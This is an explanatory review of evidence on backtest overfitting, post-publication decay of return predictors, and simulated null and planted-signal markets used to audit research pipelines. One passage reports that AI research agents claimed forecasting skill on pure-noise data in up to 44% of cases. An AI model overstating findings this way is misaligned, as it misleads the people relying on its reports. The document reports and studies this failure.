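Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared back-tests with live results for 215 "alternative beta" strategies, which are fixed trading rules that investment banks sell to institutions. Most aim to earn the returns associated with a known pattern, such as the tendency of cheap shares to do well. The back-tests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the back-tests and 0.31 live. Only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their back-tests, and 65 had negative live Sharpe ratios. The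 published abstract, reprinted in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018), gives the median fall as 73%.

Noise cannot plausibly explain a fall of 0.89. For records of these lengths, the difference between one strategy's two Sharpe ratios has a standard error of about 0.56. Averaging over 215 independent strategies would reduce that to 0.04. The strategies are not independent, because they trade in the same markets, but even if their differences had an average correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 0.25, less than a third of the fall.

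Trying many versions of a rule and keeping the best could account for the whole 0.89 drop in the Sharpe ratio. A Sharpe ratio estimated from 10.7 years of data has a standard error of 0.31, so the drop is 2.9 standard errors. The best of about 300 independent versions should exceed its true value by that much through luck. A bank's developers could easily try 300 versions, though nobody outside the banks knows how many they tried.

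Two details support overfitting as the explanation. The most complex strategies, with many rules and parameters, lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratios than the simplest did, and more parameters allow more versions to be tried. Strategies meant to profit from cheap shares moved with cheap shares in the back-tests but not reliably afterwards, so a few bad years for cheap shares can't fully explain the strategies' decline. However, complex rules may also be more fragile when markets change, and LeCompte lists market adaptation as a possible cause alongside overfitting.

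The 73% figure probably understates the fall across all the strategies the banks launched. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), the researchers started from a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept only unique ones with enough data. Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports a 90% fall for strategies that banks had withdrawn, and notes that investors typically allow for a 50% fall.

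### A larger sample, and the timing of launches

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, repeated the exercise with 1,726 strategies from ten institutions and records up to 2025. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data. The paper mainly compares the last year before launch with the first year after it, scaling returns to 10% volatility so that a 4.1% return corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.41. The average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 to 0.10 before trading costs. The proportional fall is close to the earlier result, although the windows are much shorter.

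Liu also regresses the live result on the pre-launch result and gets a slope of 0.137, where 1 would mean that performance carried over in full. But one year of returns on each side is very noisy. Even without overfitting, the slope would be $\tau^2/(\tau^2+1)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true Sharpe ratios. This gives 0.14 when $\tau$ is 0.4. The weak link between the two records is about what noise would produce, as with Quantopian, so the fall in the average is the stronger finding.

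When Liu measures live returns relative to the average of similar strategies, the slope drops to 0.034. Liu concludes that back-tests mostly reflect good conditions that helped a whole group of strategies before launch. Part of the drop in slope comes from a change of units, because the raw returns are scaled to 10% volatility and the relative returns are not. If a typical strategy had 5% volatility, the change of units alone would halve the slope.

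The timing of launches is more direct evidence for shared conditions. Liu sorted strategies by how well their group had done in the year before launch, compared with its long-run average. Those launched after the weakest years improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those launched after the strongest fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Some of this is arithmetic, because an unusually good year for the group raises the pre-launch figure for every strategy in it. A lucky year for the group could also produce this pattern without a regime change. Investors still have reason to expect less from a product launched after a strong year for its group.

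Liu's formal regression does not support the same conclusion. It defines decay as the live return minus the earlier return, so its positive coefficient on strong pre-launch conditions means that strategies launched after such conditions held up better than their peers, the opposite of Liu's reading. The suggested discount is also too steep. Liu would cut the expected live return by 5 points for each standard deviation of pre-launch strength. But the strongest and weakest fifths of a normal distribution are on average 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the gap of roughly 5 points between them implies a cut of about 2 points per standard deviation.

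The number of similar products launched in the same year made no difference to the average fall. This is mild evidence against crowding as the cause, although the number of launches is a poor measure of how much money investors put into the products.

### Stock-return predictors after publication

Academic journals, unlike banks, publish the date on which other traders learned of a strategy, so researchers can look for the effect of publicity. The predictors in this literature are company characteristics, such as recent share issues or asset growth, that have been followed by higher or lower share returns. To test one, a researcher ranks stocks by the characteristic, buys those at the favourable end and bets against those at the other. The predictor's return is the difference between the two groups' returns.

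In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff rebuilt 97 predictors from 80 studies and followed them to 2013. They split each predictor's record at the end of the original study's sample and again at that study's publication, on average 56 months later.

| Period | Average return per month | Estimated fall from in-sample | Estimated fall after removing effects common to each month |
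|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.58% | | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.40% | 26% | 31% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% | 53% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from the ratios of the averages because the regression compares each predictor with itself. The returns after publication are live, except that they exclude trading costs. Some of the middle-period data may already have existed when the original researchers finished their papers.

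McLean and Pontiff argue that returns produced by data mining should disappear as soon as the original sample ends, because they are absent from new data. Data mining can therefore explain at most the 26% fall between the end of the sample and publication, which also includes any losses from early trading by people who had read the working paper. Publication cannot increase the effect of past data mining, so they attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

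The 26% upper bound is uncertain. It corresponds to a monthly fall of 0.150 percentage points with a standard error of 0.077, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 52%. It is also an upper bound only if returns in the middle period are not biased upward. If journals were less likely to publish a predictor that had just failed on new data, the published predictors' returns in that period would be inflated, and data mining could account for more than 26%.

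The three possible causes have different implications that researchers can check.

| | Overfitting | Trading by informed investors | Regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When returns fall | At once, in any new data | As traders learn of the pattern | Around the same date for many predictors |
| Similar predictors that nobody published | Fall as much | Fall less, unless traders find them too | Fall as much |
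| Short selling in the stocks concerned | No change | Increases | No particular change |

The timing of the fall in returns does not fit overfitting well, because returns in the first 12 months after the original samples were about the same as in-sample and fell only later. But a single year is a noisy measure. Scaling up the standard error for the whole middle period gives a standard error of roughly 0.17 points for 12 months, which is larger than the fall that McLean and Pontiff were looking for.

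Predictors with higher in-sample returns fell by more. McLean and Pontiff read this as a sign that traders went after the most profitable ones, but their own regression implies that the extra decline came before publication. A predictor earning 1% a month in-sample would earn 0.38 percentage points less than that between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.55 points less after publication. One earning 0.3% would lose nothing before publication and 0.17 points after it. Publication would therefore lower both returns by about 0.17 points. Selection would produce this pattern, since the highest in-sample returns contain the most luck, but early trading on working papers could too.

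The evidence from trading activity is harder to explain by overfitting. In-sample, short selling was already heavier in the stocks that the predictors bet against than in those they favoured, by an average of 0.14% of shares outstanding. This gap widened by 0.32 percentage points after publication. Before publication, a predictor's return rose by about 0.75 points for each point earned by other unpublished predictors and hardly moved with published ones. After publication, it hardly moved with unpublished predictors and moved about as strongly with published ones. Chance patterns in old data would not produce this shift, but funds trading a whole set of published strategies could.

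Trading volume and short interest indicate that some informed trading almost certainly happened, but they don't measure how far it moved returns. It is therefore unclear how much of the 58% that trading explains.

### Whether the predictors were ever real

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) counted more than 300 published factors and argued that many were lucky findings, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Where's the Beef?* (2022). They proposed a much higher threshold than the usual t-statistic of about 2, according to *QRAFTI* (2026), a paper on AI agents for financial research. The best of a few hundred worthless trials would easily exceed the usual threshold by chance.

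Publication exaggerates the returns of weak predictors much more than those of strong ones. Suppose journals accept only results with a t-statistic above 1.96. For a predictor whose true t-statistic is 1, the accepted estimates average 2.5, so 60% of the reported return is luck. That share falls to 28% for a true t-statistic of 2 and 8% for 3. The predictors that McLean and Pontiff collected had an average in-sample t-statistic of 3.55, which suggests that many were well above the cutoff.

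Chen and Zimmermann use this kind of reasoning in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022). From three large collections of predictors, they estimate that luck accounts for only 10 to 15% of in-sample returns on average, and that fewer than 6% of the predictors point in the wrong direction. They also find a much larger bias in attempts to time the whole stock market, which fits the poor record of equity-premium predictors.

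In *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true* (2022), Chen replies to the sceptics with a bound on the share of false findings that does not depend on knowing how many trials researchers ran. A simple version uses predictors that a computer generated without any judgement. In one set of 29,000, about 6,000 had t-statistics above 2 or below -2. If all 29,000 were worthless, about 1,300 would have done so by luck, so at most 22% of the 6,000 are false. The share should be no higher among published predictors, provided that academics choose at least as well as a blind search. Chen estimates that at least 75% of published predictors are true, or 91% with more refined methods.

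"True" here means only that the expected return in the original period was not zero. A predictor can pass this test even if its return is badly exaggerated or too small to cover trading costs.

Chen and Zimmermann tested whether the original results reappear with the original methods, and they nearly always do. Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) tested whether the results survive a different way of building the portfolios. They rebuilt 452 predictors while limiting the influence of very small companies, and 65% then had t-statistics below 1.96. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a predictor that works mainly among tiny companies passes the first test and can fail the second even if its original result wasn't due to luck.

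Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen tested 153 factors in 93 countries, and most of them replicated out of sample, as Liu reports. An accident of US data should not recur in other countries, so this is good evidence that overfitting did not create most of the patterns. It is weaker evidence about the size of the US returns. Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, found that Sharpe ratios abroad were 25% to 50% lower than the original US ratios. The gap was about 90% before they adjusted for the smaller number of stocks in foreign markets, because a portfolio of fewer stocks carries more risk for the same pattern. Most of their foreign data begin around 2000, after many of the predictors had been published, so traders could have caused the lower Sharpe ratios abroad as easily as overfitting.

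### Published predictors against a blind search

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) built the set of 29,000 for *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* by having a computer form simple ratios and scaled changes from 242 items, nearly all from company accounts. For each of 199 published predictors, they selected every ratio with a t-statistic beyond 2 over the same years as the original study, then followed the predictor and the selected ratios on later data.

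The published predictors kept 53% of their original returns and the mined ratios kept 51%. The search even found many of the patterns that academics had published, such as lower returns for companies that invest heavily or issue new shares.

This comparison covers the same period for each published predictor and its mined counterparts, so a regime change that affected both groups equally cancels out. Most of the mined ratios had never appeared in a journal. If publication itself had caused a large part of the decline, returns should have fallen further in the published group, but they did not. The main way publication could still explain much of the decline is if traders who acted on a published predictor also drove down the returns of its unpublished counterparts, which is plausible given how similar the ideas are.

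The comparison cannot show how much of the fall of about half in both groups came from selection, because both had to have good in-sample results. It does show that academic judgement added little protection. Predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for risk fell by 71%, against 42% for the others, although with just 36 such predictors the difference is only marginally significant.

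A predictor found by searching through data can also keep working afterwards if the data contains real patterns. Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of search over 3,160 portfolios based on the letters in companies' stock symbols, and the winners earned nothing afterwards. The accounting search was almost ten times as large, yet half of its returns survived.

### A break in the early 2000s

The strongest evidence for a changing market comes from a regression by Chen and colleagues that includes an indicator for the years after 2004. Returns after 2004 were lower by 60% of the original level. After accounting for this drop, the regression shows no clear change at the end of the original sample for predictors without a risk explanation, with an estimated rise of 0.7% and a standard error of 14.5 points.

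Overfitting should produce a fall at the end of each predictor's own sample, whatever the year, but there is no sign of one here. The standard error allows for a fall of up to about 28%, so the result is compatible with the 10 to 15% that Chen and Zimmermann attribute to luck, but hard to reconcile with overfitting as the main cause.

In an example from the same paper, Chen and colleagues used only data from 1963 to 1980 to pick the 20 accounting items with the best average results. Over the next 24 years, from 1981 to 2004, returns on these items were on average no lower than before. From 2005 to 2022, they were only about 40% as high.

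McLean and Pontiff had tried to rule out such a break. The fall after publication remained when they allowed for a time trend and a change after 1993, and when they removed all effects common to a given month in a separate test. But their data end in 2013. More than half of their predictors had been published by 2001, so they had relatively few unpublished ones left for comparison in the years after 2004.

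Informed trading could still have contributed to a break in 2004. Chen and colleagues mention the spread of the internet and information technology as a possible reason for the decline. Cheaper data and trading would have allowed investors to exploit many patterns at once, published or not. In that case, the regime change would itself be an increase in informed trading, and researchers cannot separate the two using returns alone.

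Falck and colleagues looked for causes by asking which predictors lost the most. They used 60 published predictors that they could reproduce, with data to 2014. Sharpe ratios fell by 43% on average after publication. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the differences between predictors, with each later year adding about 5 percentage points to the fall. Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. These were the number of operations in a predictor's formula and how much its in-sample result depended on a few stocks or a few extreme observations. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a predictor explained almost nothing more.

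This work does not show that overfitting caused most of the average fall, though Liu cites it for that claim. If every predictor had lost 30 points to informed trading, that loss would account for most of the average fall but none of the differences between predictors.

The effect of publication year is also ambiguous, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge. Later researchers may have searched harder for the remaining predictors, or traders may have become faster. A break in returns in 2004 would produce a similar trend without either. For a predictor published at the start of 1990, about 38% of the record after publication falls after 2004, while for one published at the start of 2005 all of it does. If returns dropped by 60% after 2004, the first predictor would lose about 23% and the second 60%, a difference of 2.5 percentage points per year of publication. The break could therefore explain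 about half of the trend.

Recent data suggest that predictors earn little for investors who trade mainly in large companies. In *What Useful Alphas?* (2026), the median predictor earned about 0.48% a month through 2005 when the portfolio could include all stocks. After 2005, among the larger companies that make up 90% of the market's value, it earned about 0.07% a month, or less than 1% a year. This 85% drop reflects both the later period and the exclusion of small companies, so it does not measure decay alone.

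## Simulated markets with nothing to predict

A null market is a simulated market built so that its returns cannot be predicted. If a research procedure finds forecasting skill there, the result is a false positive. Running the procedure on many null markets shows how often it produces false positives.

Formally, the expected return is zero given everything that has happened so far, $E[r_t \mid \text{past}] = 0$. If a position $w_{t-1}$ depends only on the past, its expected profit before costs is

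$$E[w_{t-1}r_t] = E\big[w_{t-1}\,E(r_t \mid \text{past})\big] = 0.$$

This holds for every trading rule, however complicated. Volatility may still be predictable, since only the direction of returns has to be random.

### Running the whole procedure on noise

The test has four steps.

1. Generate a null history of the same length as the real data.
2. Run the entire research procedure on it without changes, including data cleaning, tuning, choice of the best model and conversion of forecasts into trades.
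3. Score the winning model on a later stretch that the search did not use.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, perhaps 1,000 times, and count how often the score passes the threshold for significance.

At the usual 5% significance level, a valid procedure should pass in about 5% of the runs. With 1,000 runs, chance alone moves that figure between about 3.6% and 6.4%. An analyst can also compare the score from real data directly with the simulated scores, instead of using a textbook formula for the threshold.

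Step 2 matters because errors often come from decisions around the model. Liu (2026, not the Liu who studied banks' strategies) tested four AI research agents this way in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, treating each agent's written conclusion as the result. On 110 simulated samples with no signal, the agents reported that their forecasts would beat the historical average in 16% to 44% of cases. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of tests, gave a false positive in 8%, close enough to 5% that the difference could be chance.

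Liu then told the three commercial agents to report success only if the result was significant at the 5% level after accounting for every specification they had tried. Their false-positive rates fell to between 0 and 3%. The true rates could still exceed 5%, since three errors in 110 samples would be compatible with a rate of nearly 8%.

### Five artificial markets

Nikolopoulos proposes a standard audit with five artificial markets. In the table, $\varepsilon_t$, $u_t$, $f_t$, $e_t$ and $z_t$ are independent normal shocks with mean zero.

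| Market | Daily return | Default setting | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | $r_t = \sigma\varepsilon_t$ | Volatility of 20% a year | Luck from searching |
| Switching volatility | $r_t = \sigma_{s_t}\varepsilon_t$, with a calm and a turbulent state $s_t$ | 10% and 30% a year; each spell lasts 50 days on average | Rescaling data with future volatility |
| Bid-ask bounce | $r_t = u_t + \theta u_{t-1}$ | $\theta = -0.5$; 20% a year | Wrong timing, or trades at unobtainable prices |
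| Common factor | $r_t = \beta f_t + e_t$ | $\beta = 1$; 20% a year from the factor, 10% from the rest | Mistaking market exposure for skill |
| Clustered volatility | $r_t = \sqrt{h_t}\,z_t$, with $h_t = \omega + 0.10\,r_{t-1}^2 + 0.85\,h_{t-1}$ | 20% a year | Standard errors that ignore changing risk |

Four of these are true null markets. The bid-ask market is a placebo, because its recorded returns are predictable but a trader could not profit from predicting them. Dealers sell at the ask price and buy at a lower bid price. If the last trade of the day is at the ask, the recorded closing price is slightly high, and the next recorded price will tend to be lower. Recorded returns therefore tend to reverse even when changes in the asset's value do not. A trader who tries to profit by selling after a high close will receive the bid, not the ask.

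With $\theta = -0.5$, successive recorded returns have a correlation of $\theta/(1+\theta^2) = -0.4$, and past returns can explain 20% of the variance of the next one. This setting is extreme because, in the standard model of the bounce, where each recorded price is equally likely to be a bid or an ask, it requires a bid-ask spread of about 1.6% of the price. By comparison, the trading cost in the moving-average example was 0.015%.

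Two of the other markets are less useful than the table suggests. The sum of two independent normal shocks is also normal, so a program that sees only returns cannot distinguish the common-factor market from white noise with a volatility of 22%. The factor would also need a positive average return, rather than zero, to test whether gains from holding it are mistaken for forecasting skill.

The switching-volatility market cannot easily expose a leak of future volatility either. Its shocks are equally likely to be up or down whatever the volatility, so a rule that used next month's volatility would still earn nothing on average. In real stock markets, volatility tends to rise when prices fall, so a leak of future volatility would help predict direction. A null market needs the same asymmetry to catch this error.

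### How the test pipelines fared

Nikolopoulos ran six simple pipelines on four of the markets, with 1,000 runs each. The table shows how often the t-statistic was beyond ±1.96.

| Pipeline | In-sample, white noise | Later data, white noise | Later data, switching volatility | Later data, common factor | Later data, bid-ask bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades at random | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
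| Picks the best of 100 random predictors | 99.3% | 5.5% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bets against yesterday's return | 5.6% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 100% |
| Changes its rule with volatility | 4.9% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Holds a steady factor exposure | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| Sees tomorrow's return | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The pipeline that uses tomorrow's return fails everywhere, as it should. The pipeline that picks the best of 100 random predictors nearly always looks significant in-sample, in line with the winning scores by number of trials discussed earlier, but passes the audit on later data. The audit therefore catches errors in timing and scoring, while luck from searching many predictors shows up only in the in-sample column.

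The rule that bets against yesterday's return fails only in the bid-ask market, where Nikolopoulos diagnoses a "severe methodological error". XGBoost, the tree-based program from the earlier tuning experiment, also failed in every run on milder versions of this market. The mistake is to count recorded returns as earnings, and the program's timing need not be wrong. The recorded return is the only return available in this simulation and it is predictable, so a program with perfect timing will find the pattern. Scoring the same positions on $u_t$, the underlying return, would give an average profit of zero and show that the timing was correct.

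The audit also needs a threshold that doesn't depend on the workflow being tested. Nikolopoulos's formal rule sets the threshold from the workflow's own scores on null data, so using future prices would raise the threshold along with the scores, and the workflow would pass about as often as a sound one. His classification of the six pipelines avoids this by using the scores of the pipeline that trades at random. A sound workflow tested at the 5% level in five separate markets would have a 23% chance of failing in at least one, so the audit uses a 1% level in each.

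The clustered-volatility market is not in the table, but Nikolopoulos used it to examine a neural network that traded the S&P 500 fund SPY. The network held a position on 69% of days in calm periods and 89% in volatile ones. On 30 null histories with clustered volatility, the same program went from 69% to 79%. About half of the increase therefore occurs even without real opportunities to predict, because volatile inputs push more of the network's scores past its fixed trading thresholds.

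### Why passing is not enough

A pipeline that trades at random passes the audit, so passing is not evidence of skill. A pipeline that passes can also miss real patterns. To measure this, Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of returns in which a fraction $\varphi$ of each day's return carried over to the next, but only after an unusually large move. A workflow chose its trading threshold on the first six years and traded the last four. The table shows how often its result over those last four years was significant.

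| Fraction carried over | After moves above 1 standard deviation (about 320 days in four years) | Above 2 (about 46 days) | Above 3 (about 3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16.2% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| 0.10 | 64.0% | 20.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 68.8% | 5.6% |

Since noise alone gives about 5%, the test has practically no power when the pattern is active on only a few days, even if it is strong on those days.

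A pipeline can pass this audit and still have errors in its real back-test, because some errors arise only with real data. Survivorship bias comes from a list of real companies, and a language model's training data describes real events, so neither can inflate the pipeline's results when an analyst replaces the real prices with simulated ones. A determined developer could also tune a pipeline to pass.

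### Real returns with random signs

An invented process may lack features of real markets that matter for the test. A null market can instead start from real returns. The analyst keeps the size of each return and flips a coin for its sign:

$$r_t^* = s_t\,r_t, \qquad s_t = +1 \text{ or } -1 \text{ with equal probability}.$$

The coin flips do not depend on the past, so the direction of $r_t^*$ is unpredictable. Large and small moves still occur at their original times, which preserves extreme returns, volatile and quiet periods, and regular patterns such as busy openings, without a model of any of them. Shuffling the returns instead would destroy the timing of volatility.

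Besides removing predictability, random signs remove the market's average rise, so a rule that always holds shares will look better on real data than on the simulated data, even though it has no forecasting skill. They also remove the tendency of volatility to rise after prices fall. With several assets, flipping a separate coin for each one destroys the correlations between them. Using the same flip for all assets on a given date preserves those correlations, because two minus signs cancel in the product of two returns.

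*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) applied this test to time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many kinds of time series. The paper mostly used them without further training. The models used one-minute prices to forecast the returns of Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts whose prices follow those share indices.

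The best forecast on the random-sign data is zero, but the models predicted moves about as large as on real data, with a ratio between 0.92 and 1.14. Their errors were also the same on both. The size of a forecast therefore doesn't show whether the data contains a pattern. The equal errors are stronger evidence against skill, because a model that used a real directional pattern should be more accurate on the data that contains it.

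### A score that a random walk can pass

Null markets can also reveal a fault in the measure of skill. Upadhyay examined a within-day rank correlation, which is the correlation between the rankings of a day's forecasts and outcomes, averaged over days. At the 30-minute horizon, a model makes 12 forecasts a day, from 10:00 to 15:30. Kronos, a foundation model trained on financial data, scored +0.188, which would be impressive for returns at this horizon.

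A trivial rule, which predicts that the price will return to its average over the past 400 minutes, did better, scoring +0.348. The next table compares its scores on real Nasdaq futures with its average scores on 200 random-sign versions of the data and on a simulated random walk with constant volatility. The momentum rule predicts that the past hour's move will continue.

| Rule and horizon | Real futures | Random signs | Random walk |
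|---|---|---|---|
| Return to average, 30 minutes | +0.348 | +0.331 | +0.303 |
| Return to average, 120 minutes | +0.604 | +0.577 | +0.515 |
| Momentum, 30 minutes | −0.119 | −0.134 | −0.133 |
| Momentum, 120 minutes | −0.280 | −0.282 | −0.326 |

The trivial rule still gets about 95% of its score when the direction of prices is random. The rest may also be due to chance, since the rule scored at least as high on 9% of the random-sign versions as on the real data at 30 minutes, and on 6% at 120 minutes.

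Two forecasts in one day are enough to show the cause. Let the price follow a random walk, $P_{t+1} = P_t + e_{t+1}$, where the shocks $e_t$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A simple rule forecasts $x_t = -P_t$, meaning that a higher price gives a lower forecast, and the outcome is the next change, $y_t = e_{t+1}$. From the first forecast to the second, the forecast changes by $-e_2$ and the outcome changes by $e_3 - e_2$. With two observations, the covariance is a quarter of the product of these changes:

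$$\frac{(-e_2)(e_3-e_2)}{4} = \frac{e_2^2 - e_2e_3}{4}.$$

$e_2e_3$ has an expected value of zero and $e_2^2$ has an expected value of $\sigma^2$, so the expected covariance is $\sigma^2/4$. It is positive because the shock $e_2$ is the outcome of the first forecast and also lowers the second. If the shocks are normal, the two rankings agree on three days out of four, so the average rank correlation is +0.5 even though there is nothing to predict.

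For $n$ forecasts a day, the covariance is the average of $x_ty_t$ minus the product of the two daily averages, $\bar x\bar y$. The expected value of each $x_ty_t$ is zero, since a price contains no information about the next shock. But $\bar x$ includes forecasts made later in the day, and a later forecast $-P_s$ contains the shock $e_{t+1}$ whenever $s > t$. There are $n(n-1)/2$ such pairs. Each adds $-\sigma^2$ to the expected sum of products, and taking the two averages divides that sum by $n^2$. The expected value of $\bar x\bar y$ is therefore negative, and subtracting it leaves a positive covariance:

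$$E[\text{cov}] = -E[\bar x\bar y] = \frac{n-1}{2n}\,\sigma^2.$$

With 12 forecasts, this is $0.46\sigma^2$. Subtracting the daily average uses future information, because nobody knows at 10:00 whether the current price will be high for the day. This causes leakage in the score even when the forecasts use only past data.

The formula covers only this simple rule and the ordinary covariance, so Upadhyay used simulation for the other rules and for rank correlations. The effect is negative for momentum rules, so the same score would unfairly count against them. When Upadhyay ranked all 30-minute forecasts together instead of day by day, the trivial rule's score fell from +0.348 to −0.026, and Kronos's fell from +0.188 to −0.032. Kronos's forecasts had a correlation of 0.86 with the trivial rule's, which explains why Kronos scored well on the daily measure. This does not invalidate its developers'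 published results, which used a different correlation that averages zero on a random walk.

### Persistent predictors unrelated to returns

A predictor can be irrelevant even in a market where returns are predictable. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, simulated this case. Their monthly returns follow

$$r_{t+1} = \mu + Z_t^* + u_{t+1},$$

where $Z_t^*$ is a slow-moving part of the expected return that the analyst cannot see, and $u_{t+1}$ is noise. The analyst regresses returns on another slow-moving series, $Z_t$, which is independent of $Z_t^*$. The true slope is zero, so the t-statistic should pass ±1.96 in about 5% of samples.

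It passes more often because two slow-moving series can drift together for years by chance. Let both have a correlation of $\rho$ from one month to the next, and let $R$ be the share of the variance of returns that comes from $Z_t^*$. In a long sample, the true variance of the estimated slope is larger than the ordinary regression formula gives by the factor

$$1 + \frac{2R\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.98$ and $R = 10\%$, the factor is about 5.8, so the true standard error is 2.4 times the reported one. The factor does not depend on sample length, so more data does not solve the problem.

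Researchers commonly use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for some correlation over time. The table shows how large a predictor's t-statistic must be, using these standard errors, for the test to have an actual false-positive rate of 5%. The values come from 10,000 simulated samples of 824 months each.

| Share of return variance that is predictable | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.90$ | $\rho = 0.95$ | $\rho = 0.98$ | $\rho = 0.99$ |
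|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.07 | 2.15 | 2.36 | 2.50 |
| 5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.57 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| 10% | 1.99 | 2.38 | 2.73 | 3.64 | 4.45 |

Ferson and colleagues focus on the 10% row, partly because earlier regressions with several predictors had explained up to 18% of the variation in monthly returns. But those figures are in-sample, and estimation error and searching for predictors inflate them. If the true figure is closer to 1%, the correction is modest.

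In their simulations, the problem disappears when the expected return is constant, so that $Z_t^*$ is zero, however persistent the analyst's predictor is. A significant result can therefore be good evidence that expected returns vary but poor evidence that this predictor explains the variation. The simulations leave out a separate bias, which arises when shocks to the predictor are correlated with shocks to returns. The dividend-price ratio has this problem because it falls when prices jump.

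Ferson and colleagues then re-examined 13 predictors from nine well-known studies. Of 17 t-statistics and R-squared values that were significant by the usual standards, seven were no longer significant under the 10% assumption.

Searching makes the problem worse, because a search for the best fit tends to pick persistent series. With 824 months of data and no predictability, the best of 100 candidates needs a t-statistic of 3.57 to count as significant. If 10% of the variance is predictable and $\rho$ is 0.95 for the hidden part, the best of five needs 3.67. Ferson and colleagues found that all the published regressions were consistent with chance after allowing for a search through ten candidates.

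They also note that the published predictors are much more persistent than typical economic series, which is what a search for spurious results would produce. The typical predictor had a correlation of 0.95 from one observation to the next, while the median for 500 randomly chosen series was 0.02. That comparison is weak because they had first converted 361 of the 500 series into changes, which removes most of the persistence.

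A companion article, *Is Stock Return Predictability Spurious?* (2003), tested several remedies in an extreme case with $\rho = 0.99$ and $R = 10\%$. With 350 months of data, the ordinary regression needed a t-statistic of 4.04. Newey–West standard errors that allowed for 20 months of correlation lowered this only to 3.77, and adding last month's return to the ordinary regression lowered it to 3.74. Subtracting the predictor's average over the past 12 months lowered it much further, to 2.28. However, this also removes the predictor's slow movements, so it would weaken a genuine predictor whose information lies in its long-run level.

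## Simulated markets with a known signal

Testing whether a procedure misses patterns requires simulated data with a planted signal, a predictable pattern of known strength. Nikolopoulos planted returns that carried over after large moves. A procedure's power is the share of simulated histories in which it detects the planted pattern.

### Estimating, forecasting and passing a test

A method can succeed on a planted signal in one way and fail in another. In the earlier example, a tenth of each day's return carries over, on average, to the next day. Suppose an analyst fits a regression to 1,000 days of this series and tests its forecasts on the next 250.

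The regression recovers the parameter fairly well. The estimate has a standard error of about 0.03, so it usually falls between 0.04 and 0.16. The regression also forecasts well, with an expected out-of-sample R-squared of 0.9% out of a possible 1%. But its forecasts will probably fail a significance test, as would forecasts made with the true parameter.

To see why, let $f$ be the perfect forecast and $e$ the unpredictable part of the return, so the return is $f+e$. The no-change forecast has a squared error of $(f+e)^2$ and the perfect forecast has one of $e^2$. The gain is

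$$(f+e)^2 - e^2 = f^2 + 2fe.$$

The average gain, $f^2$, is small compared with the noise, $2fe$. Over $n$ forecasts, testing whether the average gain is positive gives a t-statistic of about $\tfrac12\sqrt n\,r$, where $r$ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. Testing whether that correlation is positive gives a t-statistic of about $\sqrt n\,r$, twice as large. With $r = 0.1$ and 250 days, the t-statistics are about 0.8 and 1.6. At the 5% level, the perfect forecaster passes the first test in about 20% of runs and the second in about 47%.

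### Why the test needs an oracle

A planted-signal test includes an oracle, a forecaster that knows the true process. If the oracle would usually fail the test too, a model's failure is weak evidence against that model. *SynTSBench* (2025), a set of simulated forecasting tasks, separates each series into predictable and unpredictable parts and calculates the lowest error that any model could reach.

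An oracle is a demanding standard because it uses parameters that an analyst would have to estimate. Suppose the carry-over varies between simulated markets, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst has 100 days of data from each market. The oracle's average R-squared is 1%. Fitting a regression and treating its estimate as exact lowers the average by one percentage point, to zero. An analyst who knows how the carry-over varies between markets would do best to halve every estimate, which gives an average of 0.5%. Half of the regression's shortfall therefore comes from treating a noisy estimate as exact, and the other half is unavoidable when the parameter is unknown.

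*The Simulacrum* (2026) makes this point about programs that select and fit a single time-series model. A neural network trained on many series simulated from the same family can approximate the best rule without fitting one model and treating it as true.

### A planted pattern in one-minute returns

Upadhyay planted a signal in real returns to find out what his tests of time-series foundation models on index futures could detect. He kept the sizes of the one-minute returns in their original order and replaced their signs. Each sign repeats the previous one with probability $0.5 + d$. With $d = 0$ the signs are random, and with $d = 0.3$ a rise is followed by another rise 80% of the time.

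The best attainable score is easy to work out if all moves have the same size. The correlation between successive signs is $2d$, and between signs $k$ minutes apart it is $(2d)^k$. For $d = 0.3$ that is $0.6^k$. If the latest move was up by one unit, the expected move over the next $h$ minutes is

$$0.6 + 0.6^2 + \dots + 0.6^h = 1.5\,(1-0.6^h).$$

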